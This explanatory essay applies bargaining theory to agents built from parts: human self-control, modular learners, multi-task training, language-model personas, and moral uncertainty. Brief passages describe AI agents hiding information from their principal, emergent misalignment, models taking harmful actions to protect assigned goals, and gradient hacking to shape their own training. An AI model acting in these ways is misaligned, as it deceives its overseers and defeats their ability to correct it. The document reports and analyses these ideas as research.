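Cutting and choosing protects each side's minimum, but there is still an incentive to find out what the other side wants or to hide one's own tastes. If Alice knew Bob's tastes, she could put just under five sixths of the cleaning in the first bundle. Bob would still prefer the other bundle, and she would get almost 75.

Protecting every part may also make the system slow and complicated, as large organisations often are, if many components have a say in each decision. Ngo suggests giving them separate areas of responsibility or reorganising them from time to time. But the components have little reason to trust that a reorganisation from the top will serve their interests.

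### Fair bargains and the independence axiom

Ngo's work draws on Scott Garrabrant's series about geometric rationality, which *unpacking geometric rationality* reconstructs step by step. Garrabrant's agent ranks policies by the geometric average of its members' expected utilities. For two members with equal weight, this is the same as ranking policies by the product of their expected utilities, which Nash's solution maximises when the fallback is worth zero to both.

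Such an agent can violate independence, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. *On The Independence Axiom* says that the standard case for expected utility depends heavily on this axiom and calls the other three relatively uncontroversial, although the pizza dispute is entirely about completeness, which is one of those three.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston, but there is an 80 per cent chance that he will get a job in California, which he would love and she would like about as much as Boston. Suppose Atlanta is worth 2 to him and 6 to her, Boston is worth 6 to him and 4 to her, and California is worth 12 to him and 4 to her.

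| Policy | He expects | She expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Boston | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 10 | 4.4 | 44 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 10.8 | 4 | 43.2 |

If California isn't an option, they choose Boston. When California might be an option, they plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the plan already serves his interests well. The last two policies give the same chance of California, so by independence that chance shouldn't affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston.

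Garrabrant says that if the job fell through and someone offered to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny, they would refuse, because they would still care about having been fair across all the ways things could have turned out. This answer requires the husband to keep his promise after he has lost, which is again the condition that deals must last.

We can describe the same plan without giving up independence. Nash's solution weights each person by the inverse of their gain, here 1/10 for him and 1/4.4 for her. A couple that fixed these weights before hearing about the job would score Atlanta at 1.56 and Boston at 1.51, so maximising the weighted sum would take them to Atlanta. The violation appears only when we compare this couple with one that never had a chance of California and therefore agreed on different weights. Whether a couple "has" one set of preferences before it bargains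 is partly a matter of definition, and some of Garrabrant's readers would prefer to call his rule a way of making decisions.

But fixed weights can't reproduce every fair bargain. If the robot can serve only one owner, giving it to either of them makes the product zero, while a coin toss makes it 0.25. Garrabrant's agent strictly prefers the coin toss, whereas an agent that maximises a weighted sum can at most be indifferent.

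### Does a merged agent have to maximise a sum?

One reader of Ngo's 2025 argument replied that two AI systems planning a merger would reject any deal if another were better for both. They would therefore pick a point on the Pareto frontier, and every such point maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights alone determine what the new agent does where the frontier is curved, but where it is flat, the systems can toss a weighted coin to decide which utility maximiser to build.

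The pizza contract fits this reply exactly. If we count David's utility twice and John's once, mushroom scores 4, pepperoni and anchovy both score 7, and sausage scores 12. An agent that maximises this sum always trades mushroom for anchovy and is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni. The frontier is flat between those two, and the 52 per cent chance corresponds to one point on that flat stretch.

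Another reader thought Ngo's example underrated agents who don't mind risk. Suppose the robot can produce 12 units a day for whichever owner is easier to serve that day and 10 for the other, and each owner is equally likely to be the easier one. Splitting its time evenly gives each owner 5.5 units a day on average. Serving only the easier one gives each 6, so both should want a robot that ignores them completely on some days.

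Ngo agrees with the mathematics but doubts that real agents can carry out such mergers. Whoever loses the coin toss has a strong reason to back out. And two neural networks can't be merged by adding their utility functions if nobody can find a utility function in either of them.

He also compares a merger to a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. If they can't consult each other every time, their choices will sometimes clash, which is wasteful. They could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account. But the other partner would have to trust the first to keep doing so once they had all the power. Most people would rather keep some control and put up with the waste.

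In bargaining terms, Ngo's objection removes some deals from the feasible set. A binding coin toss for everything is better in expectation for both agents than a compromise worth 0.4 to each. If the loser can back out, the coin toss is no longer available, and the compromise becomes Pareto-optimal among the deals they can keep, even though it maximises no weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem about weighted sums assumes that agents can randomise, so it doesn't apply when they can't commit to the result.

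The two sides therefore agree about the theorem but disagree about what agents can verify and enforce, which could differ between a marriage, a merger of companies and a pair of AI systems that can read each other's code. The argument between Wentworth and Petersen is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Petersen has answered the mathematical question of whether avoiding dominated plans requires complete preferences. Neither side's proofs cover the empirical question of whether training would leave gaps in a real AI system's preferences alone or close them as a contract would.

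### Parts that someone designed

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more precise criterion for when parts belong together. It gives each part a set of beliefs and a measure of welfare, then combines the beliefs by a weighted geometric average. A group is unanimously compositional if every member's expected welfare is at least as high under the combined beliefs as under its own.

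This resembles the requirement that nobody accept less than their fallback, with a component's beliefs in place of the fallback. But a component can pass the test without being able to leave the group. The definition also derives welfare from the component's predictions, so the component doesn't need wishes separate from its beliefs. The definition can identify groups whose members would have a reason to stay together if they could choose, but this doesn't show that they bargained.

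Engineers can also build the conditions for bargaining into a system. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which AI agents bid for the chance to act. They earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and they gradually specialise. Each agent has something to gain and can decline to bid. The marketplace enforces payments, so the agents don't need to trust each other. However, they compete for money that the designers created, under rules that the designers can change.

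Principal-agent theory may be more useful than bargaining theory for systems like this. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) starts from one party, the principal, who wants a job done, and several AI agents who know things the principal doesn't. If the agents have acquired goals of their own, they may hide information, and the result may differ from what the principal intended, a gap the paper calls agency loss. The problem is then to design incentives and checks that reduce this loss, and the agents have no claim to a fair share.

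Which of the two theories fits better depends mostly on the fallback. If the owner of a system can replace a component that doesn't cooperate, the component has little to bargain with, and the principal-agent model fits better. If the owner can't do without the component, or can't tell which component is causing trouble, refusing to cooperate becomes a real option and bargaining theory starts to apply. A component could move from the first case to the second as the system comes to rely on it, even if its goals stay the same.

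## Is there evidence that parts of brains and AI models bargain?

A component can bargain only if it has stable values, a fallback if there is no deal, some model of the other parties and a way to make deals last. Theorists can assign all four to an imaginary committee, but they are harder to find in a person or a trained network.

### Bargaining with future selves

The best-developed claim about people concerns self-control. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, treats a person as a series of selves who want different things because they choose at different times. He starts from experiments in which people and animals value a delayed reward at roughly

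value now = value if immediate / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones.

Suppose Alice is trying to stop drinking. She can have a drink worth 60 to her, or stay sober and get a benefit worth 100 five days after she would have had the drink. Let k be 0.2 per day. Ten days before the drink, it is worth 60/3 = 20 to her and staying sober is worth 100/4 = 25, so she plans to stay sober. When the drink is in front of her, it is worth 60 and staying sober is worth 100/2 = 50. Her preference reverses two and a half days before the drink.

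This can't happen if she discounts exponentially, valuing a reward A after a delay D at Ae^(−kD). *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* explains that the two curves then never cross. Each day of waiting multiplies both values by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

Now suppose Alice faces the same choice every ten days and thinks about the next four occasions. The table shows what each pattern is worth to her when the first drink is in front of her.

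| Today | The next three times | Value to Alice today |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | Stays sober | 114 |
| Stays sober | Stays sober | 104 |
| Drinks | Drinks | 101 |
| Stays sober | Drinks | 91 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between today's Alice and her later selves. Whatever they do, she gets 10 more by drinking now, but she would rather all of them, herself included, stayed sober than drank. Ainslie proposes that she treats today's choice as a test case. If she expects to do next time whatever she does now, her only options are 104 from always staying sober and 101 from always drinking, so she stays sober. But if she can convince herself that today is an exception, she can hope for 114 by drinking now and staying sober later.

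On this account, willpower is a deal that lasts only as long as Alice believes in it. Ainslie uses this to explain why one lapse can end months of abstinence. Once the rule looks broken, today's self has less reason to keep it. He also thinks it explains why Alcoholics Anonymous asks members to resolve to stay sober one day at a time, since someone whose grand resolutions have all failed may still believe they can keep a small one.

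### What the experiments on people show

Two experiments, one by Kirby and Guastello and one by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, have directly tested the idea of a test case. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes their design. People chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one on several occasions, such as every two weeks. One group chose freely each time. A second did too, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would usually predict the later ones. A third had to make one choice for the whole series.

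The suggestion made people more patient, and the forced choice made them even more patient. The review counts four experiments on grouping choices this way, three of which had positive results.

The third group's result can be explained without bargaining, because a single decision-maker who adds up the discounted values of a whole series would also become more patient. In Alice's case, the drink is worth more than staying sober on one occasion (60 to 50) but less over four (101 to 104). *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, notes that only hyperbolic discounting predicts this effect. The forced choice is therefore evidence about the shape of people's discounting, but it provides little evidence about how many parties are involved.

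Stein and Madden (2021) designed a more exact test of this additive model in *Choice bundling, unpacked*. They had 252 people make choices about single rewards and bundles of three and nine, and compared the effect of bundling with what simple addition predicts. A mismatch would count against simple addition, but it wouldn't show that successive selves had made a deal, since people could combine rewards in some other way.

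The second group is more informative because nothing bound these people to their first choice. Adding up the rewards that today's choice produces can't explain why they became more patient. But a single decision-maker that forecasts its own behaviour could do the same calculation as Ainslie's selves. The experimenters' remark may also have made people want to look consistent.

Ainslie cites another experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or a placebo they couldn't tell apart from it. Believing they had drunk alcohol increased their craving, but the alcohol itself did not. This fits his view that a lapse does harm because of what the person concludes from it, though the experiment shows only that beliefs affect craving.

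Brain imaging hasn't settled the question either. In one study that Ainslie describes, Luo and colleagues found pairs of rewards, one sooner and one later, that a person liked equally when choosing between them. When the researchers offered the same rewards separately, the brain's reward centres responded less to the later one. Something about having to choose apparently makes people value the later reward more. Ainslie thinks this could be intertemporal bargaining, but he calls the imaging evidence far from definitive, and in 2013 he knew of no brain activity that corresponded to such bargaining.

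Another rival explanation is that bad habits run automatically, without any bargaining or valuation. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, argue against this. Smokers are more likely to abstain if they are paid a small amount each day to do so, which wouldn't happen if the habit ran regardless of consequences. A driver who heads for her old office by mistake turns round as soon as she notices, but a relapsing smoker on her way to buy cigarettes keeps going after realizing what she is doing. Wang and Monterosso recommend that people see each cigarette as a sign of their general policy. This advice is close to Ainslie's test case, and it works equally well for a single decision-maker.

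Ainslie's selves meet some of the conditions for bargaining. Each has preferences, can predict the others and can fall back on taking the drink. Enforcement is the weak point, because tomorrow's Alice can't punish today's. Ainslie answers that the deal enforces itself, because today's Alice already cares about the later rewards that a lapse would put at risk. That may be enough to keep her sober, but the later selves never make or refuse an offer. Today's self makes the whole decision, using a forecast of what they will do.

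### A separate learner for each need

Other researchers have built the parts themselves. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal with four needs, such as food and water, on a grid where each resource was most plentiful in a different place. The animal could see only the squares around it. Its internal level of each resource started at 0.5 and slowly fell, and its aim was to keep each level at 5.

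The researchers compared two learners of equal size, with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. One was a single network rewarded for reducing the total shortfall. The other consisted of four smaller networks, or modules, one for each need. Each module received the same input as the single network but got a reward only for its own need.

Each module learned a Q-value for every move, an estimate of the future reward that move leads to. The agent added up the four modules' Q-values and usually took the move with the highest total. Suppose the food module gives north 5 and south 1, while the water module gives north 2 and south 5. The totals are 7 and 6, so the agent goes north.

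A single learner has to try enough random moves early on to find out what the world contains. The modular agent, with almost no random exploration, did as well as the best single learners did with a carefully chosen amount. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one module's goal makes the agent explore in ways that help the other modules learn. When the agent goes to find water, for example, the food module learns about places it would never have led the agent to.

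The modular agent also coped better with damage. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed the reading for one need at 20, a level neither agent had encountered before. The single learner got worse at meeting the other three needs and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent was almost unaffected.

The same researchers' follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that these advantages may explain why people so often describe themselves as made up of several selves. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the subagents in that study as competing when the agent selects an action.

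The modules compete for control, which is not the same as bargaining. Each module has stable values of its own, because the designers gave it a separate reward, but it can't refuse a move, so it has no fallback. Its input includes the levels of the other needs but not what the other modules will do. The standard training rule estimates the value of each move as if that module would choose all the later ones. The food module also can't give way now in return for a concession later.

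The modules combine their values by the largest-sum rule with equal weights. The rule depends on the units used, but this caused no problem here because all four needs had the same scale. Training also gives no incentive for exaggeration, because it rewards a module for accurate estimates and not for getting the action it values most highly chosen.

The study shows that separate modules can be useful, but not that brains contain them. Millidge, Song and colleagues propose a simple circuit in the basal ganglia, an evolutionarily old part of the brain. It learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water, and weights these values by the animal's current needs. A thirsty animal looks for water because thirst has changed a weight. If brains work like this, an animal can have competing needs without any part of its brain having to bargain with another.

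### Nash bargains between training tasks

Engineers have also used Nash's solution to train a neural network. When one network learns several tasks, changing its parameters to improve one task may hurt another. Each task has a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters affect that task's error most quickly. The usual method adds up the errors and follows the combined gradient, so tasks with large gradients dominate.

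In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) treat each training step as a new bargain between the tasks a model is learning. The tasks can agree on any change to the model's parameters up to a certain size, and if they don't agree, the parameters stay the same. Each task's utility is approximately how much the change reduces its error.

Nash's solution multiplies each task's gradient by a weight and adds them up. If gᵢ is the direction that helps task i and αᵢ is its weight, the update is

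Δθ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · Δθ).

The denominator is the task's gain, so each task's weight is the inverse of its gain, just as in Alice and Bob's bargain over the robot.

Suppose two tasks have perpendicular gradients of lengths 10 and 1. A step of length 1 along the sum of the gradients gives the first task a gain of 9.95 and the second a gain of 0.10. Nash's solution scales both gradients to the same length before adding them, so a step of length 1 gives gains of 7.07 and 0.71. The product of the gains rises from about 1 to 5.

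Navon and colleagues thought scale invariance was the only one of Nash's axioms that was not obviously natural here, but they defended it because it stops a task from dominating just by having larger numbers. This makes it the most useful axiom for this purpose, even though it describes human bargainers worst.

They compared their method with others that train one network on all the tasks. The table gives the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task.

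| Data | Nash bargaining | Adding up the errors | Best other shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 properties of molecules | 62% worse | 178% worse | 77% worse |
| Three tasks on indoor images | 4% better | 6% worse | 1% better |
| Two tasks on street images | 7% worse | 23% worse | 6% worse |

In a fourth test, a simulated robot learned ten jobs such as pressing a button or opening a window. The Nash method succeeded 91 per cent of the time, about as often as ten separately trained networks (90 per cent). The next best shared method succeeded 84 per cent of the time, and a plain shared network 49 per cent.

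Much of the advantage may come from ignoring units. On the molecules, a simple method that adds up the logarithms of the errors did 78 per cent worse than separate networks, but it still beat nearly all the more elaborate methods. The bargaining is also slow. In the robot test, a training episode took 41 seconds, compared with 7 for the plain network. Recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps cut this to 8 seconds, but the success rate fell to 87 per cent.

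None of this is evidence that tasks bargain, because the designers impose the bargain on them. Navon and colleagues defined the players, their utilities and what would happen without agreement. A task can't hold out for a better update, and it has no information about the other tasks. The algorithm carries out each deal immediately, so the deals don't depend on promises.

Later work has the same structure. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives each task its own bargaining power. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the method to merging specialised subnetworks, called experts, within a network. It treats the experts as players, but like the tasks, they cannot refuse.

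### Inconsistency and role-play in language models

Developers don't build language models with separate modules for separate values, so any bargainers inside one would have to arise during training. Models give inconsistent answers about what matters most, as a model with several sets of values might.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models ranked ten values, such as tradition and benevolence, on an abstract questionnaire with how they prioritized them when choosing in concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted a given value's priority in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 expected by chance. Abstract values concerned with society as a whole tended to lose priority in the conflicts, while practical and personal ones gained. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to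 Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, also concludes that models have structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them.

Inconsistency of this kind is weak evidence for separate parties. A single system would shift in the same way if its judgement depended on the details of the question, and people also answer differently when a question becomes concrete. Most models shift in the same direction, which suggests a common effect of the question or of their training.

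In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) instructed five small and mid-sized models to adopt two opposing personas at once, such as a buyer and a seller or a risk-seeker and a risk-avoider. The instructions gave both personas equal authority and included no rule for settling conflicts between them. The models answered 20 questions for each of eight pairs of personas, and another language model classified the answers.

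When the researchers asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72 per cent of the time. In ordinary answers, they said the personas were incompatible only 22 per cent of the time. They mentioned some tension in another 36 per cent of answers and none in the remaining 42 per cent.

In 45 per cent of the answers, the models followed only one persona. They offered a compromise in 30 per cent and answered separately for each persona in 23 per cent. Of the compromises, 35 per cent favoured one side rather than falling in the middle of the researchers' scale. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, the buyer dominated 48 per cent of all answers and the seller 14 per cent.

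These results resemble the outcome of an unequal bargain, but both personas came from the prompt, so this is role-play. The buyer had nothing to lose if the seller refused, and it disappeared at the end of the answer. The models were more likely to answer for each persona in turn when the prompt named them separately, and more likely to take a side when it blended their traits into one description. These changes in wording affected the mix of answers about nine times as much as ordinary paraphrases did, but had much less effect on which side the answers favoured.

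### Personas that last

Some personas last longer than a role assigned in a prompt. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity would have a language model's beliefs and desires, if there are any. Recent work suggests that training gives a model a default assistant persona and that other recurring personas correspond to directions in its internal activity, called persona vectors. On an older view, a model can play almost any character, and each character lasts only as long as the conversation.

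The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave like a villain in unrelated conversations. A group of attitudes seems to change together. Beckmann and Butlin take such findings seriously enough that two of their three leading candidates for a mind involve personas.

Researchers can also find and change these structures. In one test from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play an engineer. When asked whether it was a large language model, it replied that it was, but also an engineer. After the researchers pushed its internal activity away from the default assistant, it denied being a language model and talked about gears and pistons. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), Ye, Wang and colleagues used small sets of examples to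 find groups of parameters that specialise in particular personas, without further training.

A lasting persona may meet the condition of having stable values. But in these experiments, researchers select or strengthen one persona, and the model's behaviour changes to match. The experiments don't show two personas that are active at the same time, anticipate each other and agree on terms.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, come closer to observing how a model resolves a conflict. They studied how five models traded off values such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They scored each value using a shared set of internal directions, then used the difference between two scores to predict which value the model would favour. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model, even for pairs of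 values whose conflicts the researchers hadn't labelled. Pushing one model's activity in these directions shifted its choices as intended for all eight pairs they tested.

Values that a model can compare on a shared scale look more like terms in a weighted sum than like parties with vetoes. One test would be to improve a component's fallback, meaning what it could get without an agreement, while leaving its values and influence unchanged. If the components bargained, the model's choices should move towards what that component favours, just as Alice's share of the robot rises when she could borrow a neighbour's. An unused fallback wouldn't change the result of a fixed weighted sum. None of these studies changed a fallback, and it isn't clear what a persona's fallback would be.

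### Does one training objective rule out bargaining?

The main argument against bargainers in a neural network is that the standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts all the parameters together to reduce a single measure of error. If part of the network pursued its own goal in a way that increased the error, training would tend to weaken that part or repurpose it to reduce the error. The part couldn't prevent this and would have nothing to bargain for. Dulberg's modules had separate values only because they had separate rewards.

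One reply is that a single objective can require many conflicting outlooks. A language model first learns to predict text by millions of authors, and it predicts better if it can reproduce the values of both sides in an argument. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* builds on this idea. It measures a part's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the part assigns to that outcome, because training a language model maximises the same quantity for real text.

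Parts of a network can conflict even when their utilities all come from one training objective. Suppose two parts give different probabilities to one of two possible outcomes. The network's combined probability always lies between theirs, so at least one part loses by its own standard. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can sometimes gain. In the theory, strengthening a benevolent persona could also strengthen its malevolent opposite. These are proofs about a model of networks, and they don't show that a real network contains parties that notice the conflict.

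Emergent misalignment supports the reply better because it has been observed. Training rewarded the model only for writing insecure code, but it also strengthened a much broader set of attitudes. Training on one objective evidently doesn't adjust each tendency separately, so groups of values may survive training as units. But a group can survive as a unit without bargaining, as when training strengthens a persona by accident.

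A model might influence how training changes it by choosing what to explore or by gradient hacking, which Ngo describes in *Coalitional agency* as choosing how to think for that purpose. Either method would require the model to understand its own training. A model that used one of them might still be acting as a single agent protecting all of its values, so researchers would also need evidence that one component was protecting its own values against the others.

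## Should an agent that is unsure of its values let them bargain?

A person can decide what to do by imagining that her values bargain with each other, even if no part of a mind ever actually bargains. Philosophers have proposed this for moral uncertainty, which is not knowing which moral theory is right. Suppose Alice has $100,000 to give away. She is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which she should fund global health, and 40 per cent confident in one on which she should fight climate change for the sake of future generations. Philosophers call these percentages her credences.

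An agent that is unsure of its values could follow the moral theory it finds most likely, but then its choice depends on how it counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each variant gets only 9 per cent, so this person would follow egoism despite being 90 per cent confident that it is wrong.

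The most popular alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Alice scores each option by how strongly each theory supports it, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory and adds the results. This is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, and it also needs a common unit for the scores.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Under ordinary majority voting, Alice's 60 health delegates could ignore the other 40. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so Alice never has to let chance decide what she does.

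Bostrom's example is someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism. Suppose the utilitarian delegates want her to give away all her income, and her egoist utility is the square root of the fraction she keeps. Without a deal, the egoists expect a utility of 0.90, because they see a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If she gives away 12 per cent for certain, they get 0.94, and the utilitarians also do better than with a 10 per cent chance of getting everything. All the delegates vote for the deal, so it wins the real vote too.

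The trick works only if some deal is better than the lottery for both sides. If both of Alice's theories value money in proportion to the amount, a 60/40 split is worth as much to each side as the lottery, so the delegates have no reason to agree on it. Without an agreement, the health delegates win the vote and get the whole budget.

Newberry and Ord use the name "proportional chances voting" for the rule the delegates believe is in force. They apply it to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that pigs' welfare matters too but clams' does not, 10 per cent that both matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. The theory she finds most probable favours the pie, while the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament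 would probably choose the curry, since no delegates strongly object to it. That is plausible, but calculating the answer requires a theory of how the delegates bargain.

### Credences as bargaining power

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with the version of Nash's solution that allows unequal bargaining power. The agent's credence in each theory becomes the exponent on that theory's gain.

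Let h be the fraction of Alice's budget that goes to health. Suppose each theory assigns value in proportion to the money its own cause receives, and the fallback is zero for both. She then maximises h^0.6 (1−h)^0.4 by setting h = 0.6, which splits the money 60/40.

If she puts both theories on a common scale and maximises expected choiceworthiness, she gives everything to health. Expected choiceworthiness is 0.6h + 0.4(1−h) = 0.4 + 0.2h, which is 0.60 when health gets everything and 0.52 for the 60/40 split. If a dollar for the climate counted more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar for health on the common scale, she would give everything to the climate instead. Many philosophers doubt that there is any fact about that exchange rate. Nash's bargaining solution doesn't require one, because its result doesn't depend on the units each theory uses.

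The result also doesn't depend on how Alice counts theories. If she splits the health theory into two identical versions with 30 per cent credence each, their exponents still add up to 0.6.

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, uses a case like Alice's and finds the 60/40 split intuitively right. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, when both theories are linear, the split is no better under Nash's solution than a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving health the whole budget. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin, and count this against the bargaining approach. Lloyd isn't sure that he shares their intuition.

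### Unlikely theories with extreme stakes

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can let a very unlikely theory determine what an agent does, a problem called fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who is nearly certain that she should give to a malaria charity but has a tiny credence in a religion according to which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If saving a soul is valuable enough, she should give all her money to the second charity to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Under Nash's solution, which is scale-invariant, multiplying the religion's utilities by a million doesn't change her choice.

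This protection is incomplete, however. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that an unlikely theory can still win if the fallback is bad enough for the likely one. Suppose two theories with credences of 99 and 1 per cent are dividing a budget, and the fallback is no worse for the unlikely theory than losing the whole budget. If the fallback is worse for the likely theory than losing the whole budget, by more than 99 times the budget's value to that theory, the unlikely theory gets everything. This is because a share of the budget matters little to the likely theory compared with avoiding the fallback.

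### What happens if the theories can't agree?

People who bargain usually have something to fall back on. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements that the people affected by a decision would reach. They measure each person's gain from a non-cooperative baseline, which depends on what people could do without an agreement. A moral theory can't walk away from the person who is unsure of it, so there is no such fact to discover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would simply choose the fallback that leads to the best advice. There are four main candidates:

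- Each theory gets its worst available outcome.
- A lottery decides which theory dictates the choice, with credences as the odds.
- The agent does nothing, or does whatever is best apart from morality.
- Each theory controls a share of the agent's resources equal to its credence and spends it on what it recommends.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the first three. Lloyd and Kaczmarek and colleagues defend the fourth.

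When both theories are linear, the first, second and fourth all give Alice's health theory 60 per cent. Lloyd shows that the first two can give a different answer if one theory is risk-averse. Suppose the health theory's utility is √h, as Bob's was for robot time.

| Fallback | Health's share, both theories linear | Health's share, health theory dislikes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for each | 60% | 43% |
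| Lottery | 60% | 50% |
| Each spends its own share | 60% | 60% |

Making inaction the fallback can change the answer even when both theories are linear. If, under each theory, the other theory's top charity does a fifth as much good per dollar as its own, and the fallback is to give no money, health gets 65 per cent.

A case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrates a further problem with the worst-outcome fallback. Abdullah has to choose between four grant proposals. He is evenly divided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

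| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat study, the two theories' worst outcomes are 10 and 0. Measured from these, eradicating the disease gives gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45, and the other two proposals each give a product of zero. Adding the rat study lowers the first theory's worst outcome to −50. The product is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so Abdullah funds cash instead, even though he would never have accepted the rat study. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using only Pareto-optimal options to find the worst outcomes, which fixes this case.

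### Giving each theory its own money

Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory. The agent defaults to the proportional split unless the theories' representatives can make a deal that benefits them all.

In one of their cases, Jane is evenly divided between a theory on which creating more happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. The first favours a fertility charity and the second a contraception charity. If she funds both equally, the effects cancel out. Each theory assigns its favourite charity a value of 10, the other's favourite −10, and malaria nets 3. The theories' representatives therefore agree to spend everything on nets, which is worth 3 to each, instead of the 0 from an equal split.

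The choice of bargaining rule matters more here than Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest. They use the ordinary Nash product, without credences as exponents, and call the difference unimportant for their purposes. Suppose Jane's credence in the first theory is 60 per cent. Their rule gives 12 per cent of her money to fertility and the rest to nets. But if she divides the first theory into two identical versions with 30 per cent each, fertility gets 21 per cent, because the theory's gain now counts twice in the product. With credences as exponents, fertility would get 17 per cent whether or not she divides the theory.

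In another case, George can spend his savings on a car or give them to a malaria charity. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits both, but he has some credence in a theory that requires the donation. Kaczmarek and colleagues would let him spend the common-sense theory's share on the car, since that theory's representative is indifferent between the two options. This avoids a very demanding conclusion, but it conflicts with their own statement of Pareto optimality, because donating everything is better according to one theory and no worse according to the other.

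Some choices don't involve resources that an agent can divide. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in it. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent that she must not. No deal is possible, so there is a 10 per cent chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper's alternative is to let the theories' representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, then take the option with the highest chance of winning, which here is not pushing the man.

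### Deals between worldviews

Some donors already divide their money between worldviews, which combine moral views with beliefs about facts. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, called this worldview diversification. Once each worldview has a budget, several kinds of deals become possible:

- In a compromise, two worldviews pool their money for a project that neither likes best. If their budgets are equal and returns don't diminish, each must think the project at least half as good as its favourite.
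- In a trade, each gives up something that the other dislikes. Jane's malaria nets are worth less than a third of either favourite, but the deal still benefits both sides because their favourites cancel out.
- In a wager, money changes hands depending on what happens. A worldview that expects a pandemic soon could take a larger share now and pay back more if none comes.
- In a loan, a worldview with an urgent project borrows from one that can wait.

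Compromises and trades can take effect at once, while wagers and loans need someone to enforce later payments. A single donor can do that for all her worldviews, but her confidence in each may change before the payments are due. If the borrowing worldview's project succeeds and she becomes more confident in that worldview, the lender could be repaid and still lose part of its future budget.

### Threats and lies among imaginary delegates

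Delegates who believe in proportional chances voting have a reason to make concessions to anyone whose vote they fear, which also gives delegates a reason to make threats. In Bostrom's example, the utilitarian delegates could threaten to vote for something even worse for the egoists than the agent giving away all her income, such as a life in prison, unless she donates more.

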